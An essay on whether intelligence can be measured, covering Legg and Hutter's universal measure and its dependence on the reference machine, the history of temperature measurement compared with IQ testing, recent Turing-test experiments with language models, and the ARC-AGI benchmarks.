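A is more intelligent on the first machine and B on the second. A leads only if the maze has more than 1.2 times the weight of the card game. B therefore leads when the two descriptions are equally long, but a difference of one bit is enough to reverse the order, because making the maze's description one bit shorter doubles its weight.

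Each score still has a definite meaning once we choose the machine. If there are four mazes to every card game, matching the first machine's weights, A will earn 0.76 on average and B will earn 0.48. To that extent the comparison with centrifugal force works well.

### How far the choice can go

Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. Their partial defence is that any such machine can run programs written for another if it first gets a translator, so changing machines never lengthens a description by more than the length of the translator. But even a 10-bit translator could reduce a weight to 1/1,024 of what it was. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, and expect that switching between them will make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

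In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove how much difference the choice of reference machine can make when nothing restricts it. They study AIXI, an imaginary agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. No computer could run AIXI exactly, because there is no general way to calculate K. AIXI uses a reference machine to judge which environments are likely, and it is the most intelligent agent only if the measure uses the same machine.

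To give AIXI a low score, Leike and Hutter work out its first action. They then describe an environment in which that action earns a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action earns the maximum reward for ever. Finally, they choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, say 99.9 per cent. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

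They can also give nearly any agent a high score. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally for as long as the agent does nothing, but never gives reward again once it does anything else. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, doing nothing scores as close as one likes to the highest score available on that machine. The same construction works for any policy that a computer could follow. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is "entirely subjective".

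Another of their reference machines makes all differences in intelligence disappear, much as centrifugal force disappears in the road's frame. Suppose that an agent has two possible actions, yes and no, and that only its first hundred actions matter. On this machine, every program begins with a hundred extra bits that determine which of the agent's answers the machine reverses. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so yes and no do equally well across the whole sum. Every agent therefore gets the same score, which is also the highest any agent can get.

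Leike and Hutter agree with the obvious objection that these machines are unnatural choices, but it's difficult to say what makes a machine natural. One could require short translators between the chosen machine and some ordinary one, but some of these machines would still qualify. A machine can favour a policy so strongly that AIXI would abandon that policy only if it expected a reward below 0.001, and still need no more than 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but it can also be short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". The requirement also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary.

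Markus Müller tried to avoid this regress in 2010. Roughly, he imagined moving at random from one reference machine to another, with a move more likely when the translator between them is short. If the moves settled into a stable long-run pattern, the machines that came up most often could reasonably be called natural. But no such pattern exists. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) again describes the choice of machine as an open question.

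The choice of reference machine matters much less for predictions than for actions. Someone who starts with strange assumptions about a sequence of 0s and 1s will see each digit whatever he guesses, and his assumptions can cause only a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent that expects disaster if it departs from its habits may never find out that it is wrong. Leike and Hutter give the example of a reference machine that favours a policy of getting only every third digit right. If AIXI uses that machine and plans far enough ahead for the expected consequences to deter it from deviating, it will get a third of the digits right, whereas tossing a coin would get half.

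This suggests making the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance over time eventually comes close to the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, since once it's stuck there may be nothing better left to do. So although the standard doesn't depend on the reference machine, few people would want to call meeting it intelligence.

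Leike and Hutter prove that there is no limit to how far reference machines can disagree, but they don't show that the machines people would actually choose disagree much. Legg and Hutter report that natural choices of machine hardly affected the order of the simple agents they considered. If one agent does better than another in every environment on a list, it also scores higher overall, whatever the weights. Anna could use this to compare two systems if one beats the other at logic, reading and planning, but only because her list leaves out environments that favor the other system. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is ever beaten in this way across all computable environments, because whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does.

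### Where the comparison fails

Physicists can choose absurd frames too, but it does no harm, because they have an exact rule for passing from one frame to another. Suppose a drone circles above the car, around the same centre but turning at half the rate. In a frame that turns with the drone, the rule gives a centrifugal force on the passenger of 140 newtons. She is also moving in this frame, at 10 metres per second, and the rule adds 280 newtons for that (the Coriolis force, which acts only on things that move in a rotating frame). The outward forces come to 420 newtons. The door pushes inwards with 560, as before, which leaves 140 newtons inwards. This is exactly what it takes to keep 70 kg moving round a 50-metre circle at 10 metres per second:

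70 × 10² / 50 = 140 newtons

The outward force is 0 in the road's frame, 560 newtons in the car's and 420 newtons in the drone's, but physicists will predict the same bruise whichever frame they use.

There is no such rule for intelligence scores. If we know only that agent A scores 0.475 on one machine, and that a translator in either direction takes 10 bits, A's score on the other machine could be anything from about 0.0005 to 1. We could calculate that score if we had A's reward in every environment and the weights from both machines, as we did for the maze and the card game. But the full measure includes infinitely many environments, and there is no general way to calculate their weights.

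*Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (2020), a post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, makes a related comparison with mass. A bathroom scale measures force, so in a lift accelerating upward at 1 metre per second squared it will show about 77 kg for a 70 kg man. He can correct the reading if he knows the acceleration, because Newton defined mass as force divided by acceleration. A psychologist who thinks a test gave too much weight to vocabulary can change the weights, but she has no comparable definition of intelligence from which to calculate the correct score.

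Physicists can also tell which frames are special. If the passenger hangs her keys from a string, they swing out to about 39 degrees from the vertical while the car is in the bend, so she can tell that the car is turning even with the windows covered. Frames without fictitious forces, where the laws of motion are simplest, serve as a common standard for the rest. Müller was looking for a similar standard among reference machines. Without such a standard, nobody can tell from a set of scores that the weights behind them are odd.

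The most important difference is that the choice of reference machine changes the predictions. The road's frame and the car's frame lead to the same predictions, so physicists can choose whichever makes the calculation easier. The two reference machines in the example lead to different predictions about which agent will earn more. If mazes come up four times as often as card games, only the first machine's weights give the right answer.

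Legg and Hutter could reply that their weights stand for how plausible each environment should seem to an agent with no evidence yet, not for how often it occurs. According to Chen, Carnap thought people used the word "probability" for two distinct things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept covered both. Legg and Hutter's weights seem to belong with the first, but a hospital choosing between A and B needs the second. It should find out how often each kind of task comes up, and then it can work out which system will do better there without settling which one is more intelligent.

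## The comparison with temperature

At the end of the seventeenth century, nobody could reliably convert one thermometer's readings into another's. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that every workman marked his tubes by his own standard. Scientists now agree on most temperatures to a small fraction of a degree. Defenders of intelligence testing can find encouragement in this history, because the first thermometers also produced numbers before anyone had a sound theory of what they measured. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) draws on Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) to explain how much work the change took.

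### From touch to fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, a tube in which a fluid expands as it warms, gives a single reading for the whole basin. But it can only rank things from colder to hotter. It can show that soup is hotter than a bath and the bath is hotter than the room, but not which gap is larger.

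People first trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with touch. NYU's lecture slides *Inventing Temperature* present Chang's explanation of why people could still trust them when they disagreed with touch, which is that a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough, but not always. In what he calls "epistemic iteration", each stage of knowledge builds on the previous one and can also correct it.

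To turn an ordering into a scale, instrument-makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried the melting point of butter, the temperature of deep caves and of the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. Newton filled his thermometers with linseed oil. According to the Whipple Museum's *Early Thermometers and Temperature Scales*, he put freezing at 0, blood heat at 12 and boiling water at 34. That places blood heat 12/34 of the way from freezing to boiling, or about 35°C, which is close to the true value.

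Boiling water was a poor fixed point unless people handled it carefully. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that it boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100.0°C in a metal one. Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air made water boil early, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The purified water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Henry Cavendish recommended hanging the thermometer in the steam instead, where the reading was much steadier. This worked partly by luck, because ordinary air is dusty. In the 1880s John Aitken found that steam in dust-free air can cool below its usual temperature without condensing.

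Chang says that people must manufacture fixed points where nature doesn't supply them. A measurement can be made up in this way without being fictitious. Scientists chose to use steam, but they had to find out by experiment which vessels and pressures would keep its temperature steady.

### A thermometer to check the thermometer

Two fixed points don't determine the temperatures between them. Suppose that three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam. In between they disagree, by the figures that the NYU slides take from Chang:

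| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

The best liquid would expand by the same amount for every degree. But to find out which liquid does so, someone has to measure the degrees with a thermometer she already trusts. More generally, to infer a quantity X (the temperature) from something she can see, Y (the height of the column), she needs a law X = f(Y), and she can't test the law without already knowing some values of X. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws).

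A strict follower of Bridgman would say that mercury, alcohol and water thermometers measure three different quantities. De Luc thought there was one real temperature and looked for a way to find it. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, mixed together, should settle halfway between the two temperatures, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2. Because mercury came closest, he concluded that nature had given it to us for making thermometers.

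De Luc had assumed that every degree takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton disagreed and thought the mixture should be hotter than halfway. René-Just Haüy, who held a different theory of heat, thought it should be cooler. A reliable thermometer could have settled the matter, but they had none that they knew to be reliable.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made more progress by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, instead of trying to show which thermometer was correct. He reasoned that a real property can have only one value in a given situation, so a type of instrument that gives several can't be measuring it accurately. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer read 360.5°C if its tube was made of one kind of crystal and 354.0°C if it was made of ordinary glass. Air thermometers agreed much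 more closely. Regnault filled two of them to different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3°C up to about 340°C.

Agreement of this kind is necessary, but it doesn't prove much. A dozen thermometers with "20°" painted on the glass would agree perfectly. Regnault could also have found several types of thermometer that were each consistent but gave different readings from one another, and he could not have used his test to choose between them. More persuasive evidence came from instruments that worked in different ways. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, with alcohol thermometers and with a thermocouple, which produces an electric current when its two ends are at different temperatures. All of them gave about −40°C. An air thermometer and a thermocouple are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, because they rely on different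 physical effects.

### Kelvin's scale and the shrinking error

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. He based it on an imaginary heat engine that Sadi Carnot had described, which has no friction and leaks no heat. The engine takes in heat Q₁ from a hot place at temperature T₁, does some work, and passes the remaining heat Q₂ to a cold place at T₂. After a first attempt in 1848, Thomson settled in 1854 on the definition

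T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If the engine takes 400 joules from a boiler and passes 300 to a condenser, the boiler's absolute temperature is 4/3 of the condenser's. If the condenser is at 300 degrees above absolute zero, the boiler is at 400.

Nobody can build this engine. But an ideal gas, whose molecules don't attract one another, would expand in exact proportion to Thomson's temperature, so he and James Joule measured how far real gases deviate from that. They forced gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but a real one usually cools slightly, and they used this cooling to calculate the error of an air thermometer. According to the NYU slides, the thermometer read 0.04 of a degree too high at 40°C and 0.4 of a degree too low at 300°C.

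They had measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so the circle had not gone away. But it had become harmless, as a later formula from the same slides makes clear. The fraction by which air departs from an ideal gas is roughly

φ = 0.001173 × (p / p₀) × (T₀ / T)³

where p is the pressure, p₀ is standard atmospheric pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. To calculate φ we need T, and all we have is the reading of the uncorrected thermometer. At 300°C and ordinary pressure, φ is about 0.00013, which corrects the temperature by about 0.07 of a degree. If the thermometer was wrong by 0.4 of a degree, the correction will be wrong by less than 0.0002. We can therefore use a slightly bad thermometer to make a much better one, and then use that to calculate φ again. Chang adds that scientists still have to check that the corrections do keep getting smaller, and that different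 gases end up in the same place.

Physicists later found a deeper explanation of temperature in the motion of molecules. In 1843, John Waterston proposed that a gas's temperature is proportional to mv², where m is the mass of a molecule and v its speed. In the modern theory, the absolute temperature of a gas is proportional to the average energy of its molecules' motion, so doubling the temperature makes them move about 1.4 times as fast. Physicists could now explain that thin gases make good thermometers because their molecules are so far apart that they hardly affect one another. Laplace had also recommended air thermometers, in 1821, but he argued from the theory that heat is a fluid, which shows that an instrument can be good even if the theory behind it is false.

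### Intelligence tests as early thermometers

Chemists and instrument-makers began measuring temperature without a sound theory, so it seems unfair to demand one from psychologists before they test anybody. The early history of testing looks like the move from judging heat by touch to using thermoscopes. Binet started from teachers' impressions of which children were bright, and wanted a more consistent measure. Later psychologists were willing to believe a high IQ score even when three teachers called the child stupid, much as we believe a thermoscope over our hands.

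Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill needed a scale with equal units to find out whether intelligence follows the bell-shaped normal curve, but they could make the units equal only by assuming the curve. They recognized this circularity in 1937, calling it "the old problem of lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps" (quoted in Akbay, 2025, *Psychometric Intelligence Research*).

The comparison with temperature also helps answer the complaint that a general factor might be only the sum of many unrelated causes. The blogger Chris Stucchio parodies that complaint by directing it at gas pressure, which nobody considers a myth even though it comes from vast numbers of molecules that move independently and matter about equally. This is a fair reply to anyone who says a sum can't be real. But physicists accept pressure because they can predict what it will do when they heat or squeeze a gas,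 and psychologists can't yet make such predictions about a sum of abilities.

James Flynn, who studied the rise in IQ scores between generations, draws a more cautious lesson in Cato Unbound's *Measuring Two Different Things* (2007). Early thermometers were open to the atmosphere, so they registered air pressure as well as heat. A 3 per cent fall in pressure, which can easily happen before a storm, expands the trapped air as much as warming the room by about 9°C. Flynn thinks that IQ tests likewise measured two things in twentieth-century America. Comparisons between people of the same generation showed a general factor, while comparisons between generations showed something quite different.

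Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin had discussed the same flaw in their 1974 article on IQ. Akbay develops the point by describing how scientists improved the thermoscope as they learned more about heat, then used the better instruments to learn still more. Someone who knows that air pressure changes with the weather can see why the tube should be sealed. A tester who suspects that a vocabulary test mixes intelligence with schooling can't separate the two without knowing what schooling adds to a score and what would be left without it, and he can't learn this from the scores alone. So the history of thermometers justifies starting without a theory of intelligence, but it doesn't guarantee that psychologists will find one.

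Block and Dworkin also accused testers of wanting to "have their cake and eat it too". A tester can answer critics who ask whether the tests measure intelligence with Boring's definition, yet still interpret a child's score as a measurement of something real in the child. Block points out in *Fictionalism, Functionalism and Factor Analysis* that the definition doesn't even avoid the critics' question, because we can still ask whether the people who adopt it use "intelligence" for the same quantity as everyone else.

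### The same loop without progress

Akbay, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks intelligence testers followed the loop that Chang describes but learned little about intelligence, because nothing in the loop was independent of the rest. They used their definitions to improve the tests, and the tests to improve their theories and definitions. Akbay calls this "degenerate bootstrapping".

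Binet revised his scale when its results conflicted with outside standards such as teachers' assessments. Henry Goddard, who brought the scale to America, did not believe in it until its results matched his assistants' opinions of the children at his institution. By 1937, Terman and Merrill were judging their revised test by how well it agreed with the 1916 version. David Wechsler criticised checking tests against people's opinions or older tests, though he then used the same kinds of evidence for his own. He pointed out that Binet had built his scale to avoid relying on teachers, and that agreement with an old test is worth something only if the old test was valid.

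Some of the changes determined in advance what results the tests could give. In Terman's first version, girls scored slightly higher than boys before age 14 and slightly lower after. In the 1937 revision, he and Merrill looked for tests that were less "fair" to one sex and removed them. They may have had good reasons, but if boys and girls then had the same average on the new scale, that could hardly count as a discovery about the sexes. The bell curve came about similarly, because the testers could get almost any distribution by choosing harder or easier questions.

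In Thomson's loop, an error of 0.4 of a degree in the first thermometer had almost no effect on the correction, but an error in teachers' judgments of intelligence can persist however often the procedure is repeated. Suppose teachers tend to mistake neat handwriting and good manners for intelligence. If testers keep the questions that well-behaved children answer correctly, the new test will favour the same children, and its agreement with the teachers will look like evidence that both are right.

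Akbay gives a more recent example, a test for children that Alan Kaufman based on two theories of how the brain processes information. Critics objected that it didn't measure the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy, which came from earlier tests. A test built on a theory of the brain might have shown that the taxonomy was wrong, but that is hard if people use the taxonomy to judge the test.

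Akbay overstates his case in places. He says that two tests having the same factor structure shows only that their contents are similar. But defining words and arranging patterned blocks have very little content in common, and scores on them correlate well. The leading tests have changed little in a century, but that isn't a sign of failure by itself, since the household mercury thermometer didn't change much either. However, physicists could explain why the thermometer worked and where it would stop working.

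### Predicting school and work

The best reply to Akbay is that test scores predict outcomes outside the tests. Lubinski (2025) writes that no field in the behavioural sciences is more "pragmatically effective, yet maligned" than the measurement of human abilities. The evidence from schools is strong. In the large English study, for example, scores at age 11 predicted mathematics results at 16.

Akbay answers that school marks are not an independent check, because exams and IQ tests ask for similar things and Binet designed his scale around school. This seems right, but much of the mathematics in an exam at 16 is new to someone who took the test at 11, so the test must have measured something that lasts and helps with later learning. That could be an ability to reason, or a mixture of reading skill, diligence and help from parents.

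Performance at work would be a better check, since few jobs resemble an IQ test. Its correlation with IQ scores is weaker, and experts disagree about how weak. Akbay cites a figure of about 0.2, which would mean that scores account for 4 per cent of the differences in performance. Defenders say raw figures like this are too low because supervisors' ratings are unreliable and because researchers can study only the people who were hired, who differ less than the people who applied.

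The corrections for these problems can matter more than the data. Suppose that the raw correlation is 0.2 and that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at only 0.5. Dividing 0.2 by the square root of 0.5 raises it to 0.28. If the scores of those hired are only two-thirds as spread out as the applicants' scores, the standard correction raises it again, to about 0.40. Together the corrections raise the estimated share of the differences from 4 to 16 per cent, but the result depends on the two-thirds figure being right. Published estimates have changed for a similar reason. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's influential 1998 review put the corrected correlation at 0.51, and in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31, mainly because they thought earlier reviewers had corrected too much for the narrow range of people hired.

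Even 0.31 may be useful to an employer with thousands of applicants. But predicting something is different from measuring it. A barometer helps predict rain, but it measures air pressure. Someone who had only its readings and the next day's weather could use it successfully for years while wrongly believing that it measured moisture in the air.

### Looking in the brain

Akbay thinks brain research may offer a solution. In 2007, Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed the Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory (P-FIT), which traces differences in general intelligence to a network of 14 brain areas. Most are in the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes, which are towards the top and back of the brain. In this theory, areas further back and at the sides first process what a person sees and hears. The parietal areas then combine the information, with help from the temporal lobes at the sides, and the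 frontal areas test possible answers and choose one.

In an early imaging study from 1988, Haier found that people with higher scores used less brain activity while they solved abstract puzzles. This suggested that intelligent brains are efficient, but later results were mixed. Men who were better at mathematics showed more activity while solving SAT problems, and among women there was no clear relation. Another study found that on harder tasks, high scorers had more activity in the networks the task required and less elsewhere. Two people with the same IQ can also have quite different brain sizes and patterns of activity.

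Akbay thinks that researchers who find out how these areas work together are learning something new, but that many look for whatever in the brain correlates best with g and then offer the correlation as support for g. If a brain measurement disagreed with an established IQ test about which of two people was more intelligent, researchers today would probably conclude that they had picked the wrong brain measurement. Joule and Thomson, by contrast, corrected the air thermometer when it disagreed with their theory.

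### What would count in favour of intelligence

Temperature acquired several things that would greatly strengthen the case for intelligence if psychologists found their equivalents.

- Instruments that work on different principles and still agree, as Pouillet's did at −40°C. Researchers would need a measurement of the brain, chosen without looking at anyone's test scores, that ranked people much as the tests do. Brain size correlates with scores far too weakly for this.
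- Corrections for known disturbances. Anyone with a barometer can allow for the effect of the weather on an open thermoscope. A psychologist would have to be able to say how many points a fever or a bad school takes off a particular child's score, and then get the predicted score when the child recovers or changes school.
- Interventions with predicted effects. A given amount of heat raises the temperature of a litre of water by an amount that physicists can state beforehand. If a treatment really raised general intelligence, scores on vocabulary, patterned blocks and memory for digits should all go up, in proportions that psychologists had predicted from how strongly each test depends on the general factor. Practice at memorising digits did nothing of the kind.
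- Units that mean the same all the way up the scale. The step from an IQ of 100 to 115 is as large as the step from 115 to 130 when we count in standard deviations, but nobody has shown that the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence.
- A theory from which people can correct the instrument. Joule and Thomson could calculate that an air thermometer at 300°C reads 0.4 of a degree too low. Psychologists would need a theory of how people solve problems that was good enough to show which questions overstate certain people's intelligence, and by how much, before anyone had compared the results with another test.

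## Tests set in advance and what happened when machines passed them

Terman and Merrill decided which questions to drop after seeing how boys and girls had answered them, so it's hard to tell which changes were corrections and which reflected their preferences. One way to avoid this problem is to fix the tasks and the pass mark before examining anyone. Two tests of machines come fairly close to doing this. The British mathematician Alan Turing described his imitation game in 1950, and the French AI researcher François Chollet published the first puzzles of a test now called ARC-AGI in 2019. Machines did badly at both for years but have now passed, and the people who ran the tests have mostly declined to conclude that the machines are as intelligent as we are.

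### Turing's game

An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. He can't see either one and knows them only as X and Y. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator. At the end he has to say which is which. He may ask about anything, from poetry to arithmetic, so he will soon catch a machine that can talk only about chess.

Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that he claimed less for it than people often suppose. If a machine does well in the game, we have good reason to think it has our kind of intelligence, but a machine that fails may be intelligent too. For example, if it refused to lie, the interrogator could identify it by asking whether it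 was a machine.

Turing was less clear about the pass mark. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, follow an interpretation with a second game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. A machine passes if it fools interrogators at least as often as the man does. If they wrongly pick the man in 30 per cent of his games, the machine must fool them in at least 30 per cent of its own.

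Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In 2014 organisers at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the test because it had fooled 33 per cent of the judges. They had mistaken Turing's prediction for a pass mark. Turing set out his test only in outline, without specifying how long the game should last or how many rounds a machine must play.

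### What a pass would mean

Anna thinks a machine that passes the test is intelligent because that is what "intelligent" means. Turing's impatience with the question "Can machines think?" encourages this reading, though he said in a 1952 radio discussion that he didn't want to define thinking. Block imagined a machine that retrieves stored replies as an objection to readings of this kind.

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that passing the imitation game is evidence that a machine thinks. We judge that other people think from what they say and do, and he thought that a machine's success in the game could justify the same inference. The inference could be wrong, and we would withdraw it if we found out that an engineer in the next room had typed the machine's answers.

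In a section of a 1948 report about intelligence as an "emotional concept", Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent. One person might therefore see intelligence where another, who has worked out the rules, sees none. Turing described an experiment in which a poor chess player plays either another poor player or someone following a written chess program by hand, and may find it hard to tell which.

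Diane Proudfoot, who also worked on the 2025 study with Temtsin, has developed these remarks into an account in which intelligence depends partly on the judge. Roughly, a machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. The word "funny" seems to work in a similar way. A joke is funny if it amuses people who understand it, and it would be odd to look for some further funniness in the words that nobody responds to. Comedians can still be wrong about whether a joke is funny, so their opinion alone doesn't settle it. But someone has to choose the audience, and whether the joke counts as funny may depend on that choice.

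### Judges who picked the machine

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an experiment with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first results came out in 2025. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human player. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. Random guesses would be right half the time, so Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators did no better than that.

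They tested three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) as well as ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa sometimes received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. At other times they also received a character to play, a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o received no character. The interrogators chose the machine as the human in these proportions of games:

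| | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, with character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, no character | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. The interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, but they did no better than chance against either model when it was prompted to play a character.

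GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is better than a pass, because a perfect imitation of a person would win only half its games. An interrogator who knew this could have chosen the player who seemed less human and been right 73 per cent of the time. *Who are you?* (2026), which reports a small game about impersonating particular people, also separates beating a person from being indistinguishable from one. GPT-4.5 was better than people at seeming human in a short chat, but that is hardly a sign that it was more intelligent than they were.

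The effect of the character is a problem for Anna, because GPT-4.5 knew as much and could reason as well without it, yet won only half as often. If passing is what intelligence means, adding a paragraph about slang and shyness made an unintelligent system intelligent. Anna could reply that GPT-4.5 had the capacity to pass all along and only needed to know its role, as an actor does. This is Block's repair again, and it answers the objection. However, GPT-4.5 without a character did not do significantly better than ELIZA, which can't do long division or summarise a contract. Since two such different systems did about equally well, the game can't be measuring much of what people usually mean by intelligence.

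The interrogators' questions help to explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing mistake or a "humanly" turn of phrase. They were more often right when they cited a player's ignorance, so a machine that knows a great deal may be more likely to pass if it hides this. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Moor's kind of inference depends on interrogators asking questions that an unintelligent system would get wrong. Turing's rules allow such questions, but few interrogators asked them, and half the games had eight messages or fewer.

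Proudfoot's account has a different problem. LLaMa won 65 per cent of its games against people from Prolific but only 45 per cent against students, who may have identified it by asking about the campus. It would be strange to say that LLaMa is less intelligent when students question it. Proudfoot can avoid this by specifying an average interrogator. But Jones and Bergen asked people which player was human, and someone can answer that by looking for typing mistakes without judging which player is intelligent.

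### Longer games and other judges

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new people and fifteen-minute games. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. The longer games gave interrogators nearly three times as many messages, but they did no better than chance at telling the two language models from humans.

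Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo. They followed Turing's description closely, with no time limit, separate rooms and a man-imitates-woman game for comparison. The results cover 37 games of each kind, and all but one participant identified the machine. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-Turbo can't pass a rigorous test, but the rigour may not be why it failed. It is an older model, and they had told it to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences, so Jones and Bergen's interrogators might have identified it too.

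A Finnish experiment removed the time limit, and some games lasted over an hour and a half, but the outcome didn't change. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, partly because there is much less Finnish than English to train on and partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the written language. They also had the model write its own instructions after showing it the game description given to human players. This answers the complaint that researchers had supplied the intelligence themselves by inventing the shy young person. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed by the preregistered standard.

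The judges did worst when they relied on language, because many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and the model could write it. But there were so few games that the result is also compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time in the long run. A pass mark of "no significant difference from chance" is easier for a machine to meet when the experiment is small.

Machines have done much worse when they had to speak. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that listeners judged the best English system human 37.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for real speakers. But Turing chose typed messages so that a machine's voice wouldn't count against it, and a flat voice isn't a sign of low intelligence in a machine any more than in a person.

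### Chollet's definition

Chollet was working at Google when he published *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. He objected to judging a machine by its skill at a task, because a developer can buy skill. One who wants a program to play chess well can write in what grandmasters know, or let it play millions of practice games. Either way the program becomes skilful, but its skill at chess doesn't show how well it would cope with a game it had never seen. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task and a single course of training, a simplified version of his formula is

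intelligence ≈ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task when it starts, and experience is the relevant information it gets along the way. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the training shows. Chollet expresses all three as proportions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.9. The first scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and the second scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. They perform equally well, but the first is more than three times as intelligent at this task. The full measure averages over many tasks, and someone has to choose and weight them, as in Legg and Hutter's measure.

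Nobody can calculate these quantities, or the K in that measure, in general, so Chollet's puzzles are a practical substitute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the same rule turning the first grid into the second in every pair. The rule might be to paint the largest shape red. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to limit priors to things small children know, such as that objects hold together and can be counted. He limited experience by giving only a few examples, and gave each puzzle a different rule so that practice on the others would help less. Keeping the test puzzles secret makes it harder to memorise answers.

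The puzzles were meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the secret puzzles of the first version scored 97 and 98 per cent. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without special training, but not that an ordinary person could solve them all.

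### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores more for using fewer moves. When the games came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, reported scores of 100 per cent for people and 0.26 per cent for the best AI systems. It also offered $2 million in prizes for closing the gap (ARC Prize, 2026).

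In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed this to the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. After each move the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its moves and brief notes. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but it named the settings, so others could check it. It also estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. The 100 per cent for people means only that every game is solvable.

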